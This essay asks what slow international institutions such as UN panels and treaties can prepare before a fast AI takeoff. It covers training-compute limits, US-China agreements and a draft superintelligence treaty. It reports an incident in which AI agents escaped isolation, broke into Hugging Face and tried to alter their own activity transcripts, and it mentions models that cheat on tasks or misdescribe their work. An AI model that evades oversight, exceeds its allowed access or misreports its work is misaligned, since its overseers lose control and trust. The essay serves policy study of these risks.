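# What slow international institutions can contribute before a fast AI takeoff

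## What a fast takeoff is and why international bodies are slow

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems of roughly human ability to systems that far exceed people at nearly everything. None has happened yet, and researchers disagree about whether one will and how long it would last, with estimates ranging from minutes to centuries. The length matters to governments because the international bodies they act through, such as the United Nations, treaty conferences and expert panels, usually take weeks to years to decide anything. If a takeoff lasts days, anything these bodies contribute must be ready before it starts.

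A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially improves one. The developer passes data through large banks of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Misalignment is mostly a nuisance in a weak system, but in a capable system that acts on its own across computer networks, it can lead to loss of control, meaning that nobody controls the system and regaining control is hard or impossible.

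An incident in July 2026 showed part of the mechanism on a small scale. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. This fell well short of full loss of control, since OpenAI found the agents and moved to contain them. Chan and colleagues worry about more capable systems that keep running outside their operators' infrastructure.

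### Takeoff speeds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured each one from when a machine roughly matches the intellect of an ordinary human adult to when it vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined.

On Bostrom's scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. People can try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties, and better solutions will replace most of the early preparations. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. That is too short to build new political systems or monitoring regimes, though people could apply existing ones to the problem. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. Bostrom concluded that in this case humanity's fate depends essentially on preparations it has already made. At the slow end of the fast range,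 he allowed for some human action, comparable to opening the briefcase that holds a president's nuclear codes, provided it was elementary or planned in advance.

Other writers divide takeoffs differently. Using older terms, *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) calls a takeoff "hard" if it lasts minutes to days and "soft" if it lasts perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count even a takeoff of months as fast. Two people who both predict a fast takeoff can therefore disagree by a factor of a hundred about how long governments would have. "Fast takeoff" is used here in Bostrom's narrow sense of minutes to days.

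A takeoff's duration is also easy to confuse with its starting date and with how dangerous it is. Bostrom pointed out that someone can expect human-level machines to be a very long way off and still think superintelligence will follow almost at once. Someone can also consistently expect a gradual takeoff to start soon and think it could go badly wrong. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, has long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, yet Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

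For a slow institution, the amount of warning before a takeoff probably matters more than how long the takeoff lasts. A body that needs three months to decide can't respond during a takeoff that lasts three hours or three days, but it could do a lot with an extra year's notice. A two-day takeoff might follow five years of public, well-measured progress, or a year of work that one company kept to itself. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use the relevant systems internally first, so a large part of AI research could become automated without outsiders seeing it. How much warning the world gets therefore depends heavily on what companies disclose and who is monitoring them.

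Whether a takeoff could happen within days is disputed. Bostrom argues that a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort going into it divided by its resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, effort rises with its ability, and improvement accelerates unless resistance rises just as quickly. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that scientific and engineering projects do not work on timescales of hours or days, though it grants that this might change somewhat in the future. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties under international law that wants states to regulate AI now, also allows that so fast a takeoff may be unachievable.

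### What is known about AI speeding up AI research

This was an argument about an abstract ratio in 2014, but by late 2026 there were measurements, mostly from the companies doing the automating.

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures use of AI, and outsiders have almost no data on how large the share now is.

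The best AI systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. But AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misdescribe their own work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The acceleration comes from a loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds better systems. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level,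 one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers at today's running costs.

The main obstacle to the loop is that ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express the balance between the two as *r*, the return to research effort. Once AI research is fully automated, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on limited data.

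Full automation has not happened, so there is a more immediate question: is the loop already strong enough to sustain itself? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work this out. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. In their model it would if

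return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1.

They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The third term is about 6.5 when they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. There is almost no direct evidence for the second term, so they solve for it. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

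They then compare this with what seems to have happened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

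I would be wrong to call this settled, and so would anyone: the authors themselves call the calibration very rough.

The 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit per point was probably rising, so the current figure may be higher. The first term is also uncertain. If the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite replace the value of 1, the threshold falls to between about 8% and 13%, and 9% is no longer clearly below it. This substitution is only illustrative, since those estimates come from particular subfields. OpenAI's 100-fold increase would instead imply a higher threshold if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not keeping pace, because the return to research would then be lower. Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not reached the point of triggering an explosion but is likely approaching it. They cite an earlier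 version of the Cunningham paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence for this conclusion.

Even the explosive cases in this literature would unfold over months or longer, rather than days. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at the cited levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks. In Bostrom's terms, that is a moderate takeoff. Training runs can take three months or more, which limits how often the loop can repeat, although developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the time each loop takes as a pivotal and neglected quantity, and finds runaway growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. The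 measurements therefore support taking an acceleration over months seriously. The case for a takeoff in minutes or days still rests mainly on arguments like Bostrom's, in which resistance to improvement drops abruptly at the critical stage.

### Why states decide slowly together

International bodies vary widely in what they can decide. The UN Security Council can bind all member states, while the General Assembly mostly makes recommendations. Some bodies, such as the small support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, serve a single treaty. Scientific panels such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) establish what experts agree on and leave policy to governments. The literature review *International AI Institutions* also includes informal clubs of states such as the G7 and G20, which can often move sooner because their members already agree on more. In networks of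 national institutes, which are looser still, agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute compare tests and methods with their foreign counterparts. Their technical staff can talk to one another directly but generally cannot commit their governments to anything.

In the bodies that do make political decisions, much of the delay arises because delegates can't decide on their own. They follow instructions from their capitals, where several ministries may first have to agree on the wording. When another delegation proposes a change, the text goes back for new instructions. Under a consensus rule, any member can hold up the result. The Security Council votes, but each of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers.

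A treaty then needs ratification, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Thirty years later, some of them still haven't, so it is not in force. Governments can move much faster when they are frightened and the request is modest, but even then a treaty can take months. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, they negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and adopted it that September, and it entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

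Scientific panels avoid most of the bargaining over policy, but they need time to build agreement on the facts. *International AI Institutions* cites the objection that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, and that AI has no comparable foundation. The same review describes a proposed AI panel that would publish structural assessments every three years, with quicker reports on special issues in between. At the pace Anthropic reports, a three-year-old assessment of the company would describe people still writing nearly all the code.

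International bodies also depend on others for their information. Researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get company data, whereas climate scientists have rich data and well-understood mechanisms. A few companies hold most of the facts that would reveal an accelerating takeoff, such as how much research AI systems are doing and how quickly algorithms are improving. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either cover internal use of AI for research inadequately or do not specify which indicators companies must report. An international body would usually learn of a change only after a company had noticed it and told its government, and that government had agreed to pass the information on.

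## The case for acting beforehand, and whether there is time

The argument that slow international bodies can contribute before a fast takeoff has four premises:

1. A body can help during a takeoff only if it decides faster than the takeoff unfolds.
2. It can help beforehand if it finishes building something before the takeoff starts.
3. Governments or companies must be able to use the result without a further international decision.
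4. States would not have produced the same thing alone.

The premise about speed looks like plain arithmetic, but comparing decision time with the length of the takeoff is too generous to the institution. Somebody first has to notice that a takeoff is under way, and somebody has to carry out the decision afterwards. The last moment at which action helps may also come well before the takeoff ends. A fairer test is

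time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until action stops mattering.

Noticing what more capable systems are doing could take up all the time available to respond, since they would presumably hide their activity better than the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

Compressing events into less time also leads to worse decisions, even within one government. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the century since 1925 running ten times faster while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to a quite different and much riskier course. A UN body would need more time than Kennedy, who could gather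 his advisers in one room, because it has to hear from governments in nearly two hundred capitals.

Much of what diplomats normally produce fails the requirement that no further international decision be needed. A pledge to consult in an emergency still depends on that slow step, as does a committee that has to meet before anything happens. A published assessment, a standing right of inspection or a rule that a named national official can apply would all meet the requirement.

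It is harder to judge whether states would have done the same thing alone. A treaty requiring a country to pass a reporting law adds little if the country was going to pass one anyway. International work adds most where one state's choice depends on what the others do. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of compulsory safety testing before release, which could give an advantage to countries that don't require it.

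### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 twenty governments start work on an emergency rule under which a warning in an agreed form from one member's designated office requires every other member to disconnect certain data centres. Negotiation takes twelve months. Ratifying the rule and setting up the offices takes six more, so the rule comes into force on 1 July 2028. A takeoff begins on 1 March 2029 and lasts three days. The dates are only illustrative.

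If the governments have only an emergency committee that needs three weeks, it decides on 22 March, 18 days after the takeoff has ended. With the rule in force, the offices can act on 1 March, because their governments made the hard decision long before.

Small changes to the example can reduce or remove the agreement's benefit. If the takeoff begins a year earlier, the text exists but the rule is still four months from taking effect. Some governments might follow it anyway, so an unfinished agreement can have some value, but nobody could rely on that. If cautious diplomats add a clause requiring a council to confirm each warning, the three-week delay returns. And if all twenty governments would have passed matching laws by mid-2028 without any negotiation, the negotiators achieved nothing.

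Nobody knows when a takeoff will begin, so we can only estimate the chance that a project finishes first. If we make the deliberately crude assumption that a takeoff will begin between the start of 2027 and the end of 2032, with each of those 72 months equally likely, then work that starts at the beginning of 2027 and takes 18 months has a 75% chance of being ready in time. The chance is 50% for work that takes 36 months and 25% for work that takes 54 months. Each month of delay lowers the chance by about 1.4 percentage points. If early dates are more likely than late ones, the first months of delay lower it by more than this, and slow projects are less likely to finish in time.

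### Which problems cannot wait

Even if there are years to prepare, the preparation might be wasted. A sceptic can argue that only alignment needs work now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over regardless of what diplomats had prepared, and an aligned one would solve the remaining problems better than they could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They see limited value in putting more effort into finding drugs by hand if AI will soon transform drug discovery, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But they think waiting won't work for several kinds of problem.

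Some problems arise before the AI that could solve them. A politician or company head might use moderately capable AI systems to take lasting control of a country. That person would then also control the more powerful systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. AI that distorts public debate might also arrive before AI that can help to govern it.

In other cases, the opportunity to deal with a problem comes before the problem itself. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how large a drone army each one builds later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a precedent set this decade could easily still apply during a takeoff.

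Better technology may not remove some delays. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. I think this is less secure than their other points, because they also expect AI systems to act as diplomats that find acceptable terms and forget any secrets they learn. Such systems could shorten the drafting considerably, but they would do less about a parliament's timetable or a minister's distrust of machine advice.

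MacAskill and Moorhouse's most interesting case is an agreement that states can reach only while they don't know who will develop superintelligence first, because the winner would have no reason to offer it afterward. The United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

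Two countries can both prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on winning everything, unless they are too confident of winning. Suppose each values a share of the total at the square root of that share, so each extra gain matters less than the one before. A guaranteed 20% is then worth about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.20. If both countries are overconfident and each puts its chance of winning at 70%, each will accept a guaranteed share of 49% or more, so a deal is just possible. If each puts its chance at 80%, each demands at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both.

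So the agreement depends on rivals being unsure who will win, and they may not be. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the US is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The promise also has to bind a winner that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such commitments credible is very challenging.

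They also describe a century of technological progress in a decade, which is far slower than a takeoff lasting days. Because negotiation is slow, having less time strengthens the case for starting early. A faster takeoff partly removes the danger of a person seizing power with intermediate AI, because the intermediate stage might last only hours. The danger remains if such systems are in use for years before the takeoff begins, which seems more likely given how capable AI systems already are.

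### The case that agreement is politically impossible

None of this helps if governments can't finish anything important in time. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that national interests, domestic politics and timing make meaningful agreements nearly impossible before powerful AI arrives. He thinks better treaty designs won't fix this, because the governments concerned don't want what the designers propose. He compares AI with the naval arms race that continued after the First World War despite its cost. The Washington Naval Treaty stopped that race in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships.

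Leicht argues that the United States wants almost nothing from other countries on AI regulation, though it might want military bases or help with export controls. Most leading AI models come from there, and it controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so it can regulate its developers through its own laws if it wants to. Leicht says he is no expert on China's internal incentives, but he argues that a Chinese-led agreement would fail without strong American support, because countries that joined it would risk losing access to American chips and models. The United States and China would also both have to let outsiders check closely guarded models and training processes.

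This counts against both the claim that states could not produce the same thing alone and the claim that there is time. But it leaves out the American interest in how Chinese companies are regulated. The United States can regulate American companies without help, but it cannot regulate Chinese ones, and a Chinese system that escaped control would be an American problem too. Leicht is probably right that Washington did not act on this interest when he wrote, but the interest still existed.

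Leicht also argues that governments disagree too much about how important AI is. His example is an American rule that sorted countries into three tiers and allowed only the top tier to import unlimited numbers of the best AI chips. India was in the second tier, and the rule divided the European Union. Leicht takes governments' muted response as core evidence that foreign ministries did not understand what was at stake. I find this unconvincing, because governments that ignored the rule lost little. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that the next US administration declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it.

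Leicht's argument about timing is stronger. Governments will keep revising their view of AI during the months or years that a negotiation takes, and each revision can undo earlier compromises. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on what seemed a marginal issue. Then AI became prominent, and officials started to see the Act as economic policy with some bearing on security. Decisions moved up from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains struck by people with other priorities, and the Act almost failed.

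It still passed, three years after the European Commission proposed it. The example shows only that shifting priorities can delay an agreement and nearly wreck it, and Leicht's argument needs more than that. But the EU has permanent institutions for making binding law, and a new global treaty would have nothing comparable to get it through such a crisis.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. They blame the failure so far on the political economy of AI and do not think better summits or clearer principles can fix it. The US and China put national advantage first, and other countries want access to the technology more than they want rules for it. International bodies lack technical staff and enforcement powers, and UN texts that need consensus tend to include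 only what the least willing member will accept.

Wilkinson and colleagues add two obstacles that Leicht treats more lightly. The first is that governments have far less money and expertise than the companies they would regulate. The EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement its AI Act, and Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. The second is that states no longer agree on what counts as credible evidence, so they cannot easily agree that a danger has become serious enough to act on. Their account of incentives is much like Leicht's, and they cite another of his essays, so I would not treat the two as independent confirmations.

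### How much Leicht's remedy concedes

Leicht expects international agreements to be reactions to events. Governments' interests could suddenly align because of a cyberattack, a weapon in the wrong hands, an arms race that becomes too expensive or a wave of migration after economic disruption. Leaders would then meet in a hurry with whatever advisers they could find. He thinks this is dangerous and cites the Treaty of Versailles as a settlement in which anger at Germany overrode expert advice.

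He therefore wants governments, including those of likely mediators such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, to reach a common understanding of AI before trouble starts. He also wants policy specialists to keep narrow proposals ready. Leaders should be able to adopt one part of a proposal without the rest, and each part should use the ordinary language of its field, such as labour or security policy.

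This concedes much of the case for acting beforehand, because people build both shared understanding and finished drafts before they need them. Wilkinson and colleagues go further, recommending ready-made agreements and finding that governments respond to crises best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist.

The dispute is also partly about what "before" means. Leicht means before advanced AI is in use and has caused visible trouble. His best example of reactive governance is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he calls preventative, since its purpose was to keep Iran from getting a bomb. By the same standard, a treaty that came after a frightening AI incident in 2027 but before a takeoff in 2029 would be reactive in Leicht's sense, even though it would count as early under the four-premise argument.

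They disagree most about a takeoff that arrives with no useful incident before it. Leaders would still need to meet and adopt a proposal drafted in advance, so by itself it fails the requirement that no further international decision be needed. It can, however, shorten the work after an earlier shock. The post-Chernobyl convention took six months, and a good draft might cut that to three. That would leave plenty of time if the shock came a year before the takeoff, but it wouldn't help if the takeoff itself were the shock.

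Leicht's approach therefore depends on the world getting a warning it can survive. The Hugging Face incident suggests that this isn't a foolish bet, but nobody can guarantee that a warning will be frightening enough to change governments' incentives and still leave them time to act.

### What governments built in 2025 and 2026

The slow route has produced a scientific panel on AI. UN member states agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they adopted in September 2024, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025. Its 40 members, who serve three-year terms independently of any government or company, first met online in early 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told them that they were "in a race against time", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific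 Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*.

They published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about 21 months after the political agreement. By the crude odds used earlier, a project of that length has about a 71% chance of being ready before the takeoff. A fuller report is due in 2027.

According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel found that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel judged that effective global governance was still possible but might not remain so for long. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines already existed, but that they were fragmented and people had rarely tested whether they worked.

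The preliminary report was to inform the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and the panel's role is scientific, so neither can order a developer to do anything. Chesterman and Hall had both worked with the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) they welcomed the meetings as the beginning of a process.

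The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faced a test that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Roughly ten weeks later, on 21 September, the panel released a brief on the incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the main finding, which is that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. Panel members also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

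Ten weeks is fast for the UN. If member states had agreed to create a panel only after the incident, and had then moved at the same pace, its first report would have appeared around April 2028. This is fairly direct evidence that building a body in advance saves time, and equally good evidence that even an existing body with no treaty to negotiate would respond too late to a takeoff lasting days.

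The US and China, the two countries that matter most, dealt with each other directly. On 25 September President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before their next meeting that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning against illusions about the differences between them.

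Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no way for either side to check this. Earlier that week, the US had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

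Much of this fits Leicht's prediction. The agreements are narrow, and heads of government made them after frightening incidents. (Trump and Xi were meeting repeatedly in 2026 anyway, so the incidents may not have caused the agreements.) But the agreements also show that the incentives were not fixed, because two governments that supposedly had no use for international agreements on AI made several within two months, before any takeoff. Both governments gave up very little, though. None of the agreements limits what a company may train or lets an inspector into a data centre, and McGuire thinks September's results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

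Longer histories support the same conclusion. States that belong to a treaty on conventional weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and government experts have met annually since 2017. Chesterman calls their progress halting at best. He observes that states tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding commitments as they became more able to deploy the weapons. He also writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious new AI institutions when UN members discussed them in 2024.

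Chesterman believes that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. He allows that swift action is sometimes possible, as with the Montreal Protocol on ozone depletion, and in his article with Hall he urges governments not to wait for an AI crisis. His view of how institutions usually change is compatible with this advice, but it suggests that governments probably won't follow it.

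Chesterman and Hall propose getting around the deadlock by starting without the reluctant powers. A coalition of willing states, scientists and companies could found an international AI agency. The agency would maintain a common evidence base, support shared testing standards and help governments exchange information about the gravest risks, but it would not license every model. Middle powers could plausibly build it within a few years, without unanimity.

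A coalition without the US or China could not limit the most dangerous work. The US has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, so the coalition would cover only about a tenth. Chesterman adds that private firms make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact, states committed to bring their own digital laws into line with international law by 2030, but only called on companies to respect human rights.

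On this record, governments can set up bodies to assess evidence or exchange warnings before many plausible takeoff dates. They have not shown that they can establish binding limits as quickly, and Leicht's pessimism about such limits looks justified so far.

### The costs of trying

A failed attempt or a weak success can do harm, most obviously by giving false assurance. A government that has signed an agreement on human control of military AI may feel less need to prepare for the other side breaking it. Legislators may put off a difficult domestic law because an international process seems to be dealing with the issue. Dozens of untested frameworks are worse than fewer tested ones if officials assume that having many frameworks means they are protected.

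How much harm an empty agreement does depends on what people would otherwise have done. It wastes some diplomats' time if nobody was going to prepare anyway, but if it takes the place of a working defence, it leaves the world less safe than no agreement would. Exercises and independent tests reduce this risk because they show which promises people can carry out.

Rules can also go out of date. Chesterman gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by prison. AI changes much faster than computers did in the 1980s. He connects this problem to a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when its risks are unclear, and harder to control later, when they are clearer. Early precedents are valuable because they last, but a space agreement that lasts 60 years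 can also do harm for that long if its terms are bad.

A technical limit based on the AI systems of 2026 might be obsolete in eighteen months, while an agreement on which office receives a warning at night could last for decades. Negotiators can set a date on which a rule lapses, or let a technical body update the limit without reopening the treaty. Both bring back some risk of delay or capture, but far less than a new negotiation would.

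The objection I take most seriously is that treaty talks take specialists away from other work, when most countries, including rich ones, already lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A national law or an agreement among five governments can usually take effect sooner. On the crude odds from the worked example, a treaty that takes 54 months has a 25% chance of being ready in time, against 75% for a national measure that takes 18 months. If both need the same effort, the treaty has to be more than three times as useful to be the better choice.

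A mutual limit on dangerous training could easily be worth more than three times as much as a limit that only one country observes, particularly if the one-country limit would lose political support as soon as a rival pulled ahead. A treaty that mostly repeats existing national laws would be worth nowhere near three times as much as those laws alone.

Domestic and international work also often depend on each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would each need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two countries could agree on when to notify each other. A government with one good team should therefore probably assign it to the domestic reporting law first, then to international work on the parts that no government can supply alone.

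## Preventing dangerous training runs

A limit on training suits a slow institution's pace better than anything else it might finish before a takeoff. Governments can spend years negotiating where to set the limit. Once they agree, an inspector or national regulator can apply it to every new training run without reconvening them.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons on and off for nine years, but once it took effect, inspectors could visit sites without a summit's approval. They made hundreds of visits in the first few years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use arms control treaties like this one as models for a full draft treaty on AI.

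A limit also removes the need to notice a takeoff in time, because the system that would have started it is never built. This works only if building that system requires a training run large enough to detect, and if whoever detects the run can stop it. Most of the dispute about prevention is over those two conditions.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They offer their fifteen articles as an illustration, call the numbers best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

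Any state could join, but the United States and China would run the agreement. They would be the initial members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and could admit other powers later. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. Both countries would use their own intelligence services to check what other members declared. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

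The limits count floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that make up a training run.

| Computation used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

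The ban would begin at a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier study by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, uses compute thresholds as a stand-in for capabilities for much the same reason.

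The draft is inconsistent about the middle band. The article requires the inspectors' approval, while the commentary describes only a duty to report. Negotiators would have to choose between them, because a disagreement between the inspectors would stop a run if approval is required but not if reporting is enough.

Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Governments would update their registers every 90 days. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because the supply chain depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes about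 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

Chips in the monitored facilities could still run existing AI models (inference). To check for forbidden training, inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of jobs the operator had declared. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

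Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough for these checks to be practical.

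A repressive government could abuse these powers. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral controls and transparency as safeguards. The comparison is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would get little in return for accepting the surveillance.

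A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. The council can then require extra monitoring, order the offender to give up hardware or call for sanctions, with force as a last resort. Before leaving, a country must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

### What happens when the two powers disagree

A deadlock between Washington and Beijing has different effects under different articles. A medium-sized run can't start if either country's inspector refuses to approve it, so deadlock is safe in that case. The director-general can also lower a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and needs the council's approval only to keep the change beyond thirty days.

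But the draft requires a further international decision before a suspected secret site can be inspected, and the council must make that decision by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one at home, in the cases where they have the most to hide.

Negotiators could fix this by letting inspections go ahead by default. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. An AI treaty with a two-member council could allow an inspection unless both members objected. However, no member requested such an inspection in the chemical weapons convention's first 25 years, and a good procedure won't help much if governments think using it is too provocative.

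### Certifying countries instead of training runs

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, leaving each country to license its own companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's rules met an agreed standard and whether its regulator enforced them. Other countries would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop selling those jurisdictions specialised chips. The international bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering work similarly.

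Auditing national regulators suits a slow institution even better than the MIRI draft does. An auditor who visits every few years can't catch a training run that takes a day, but a competent national regulator can, and the auditor's job is to make sure there is one. Companies would also not have to show their models to foreign inspectors.

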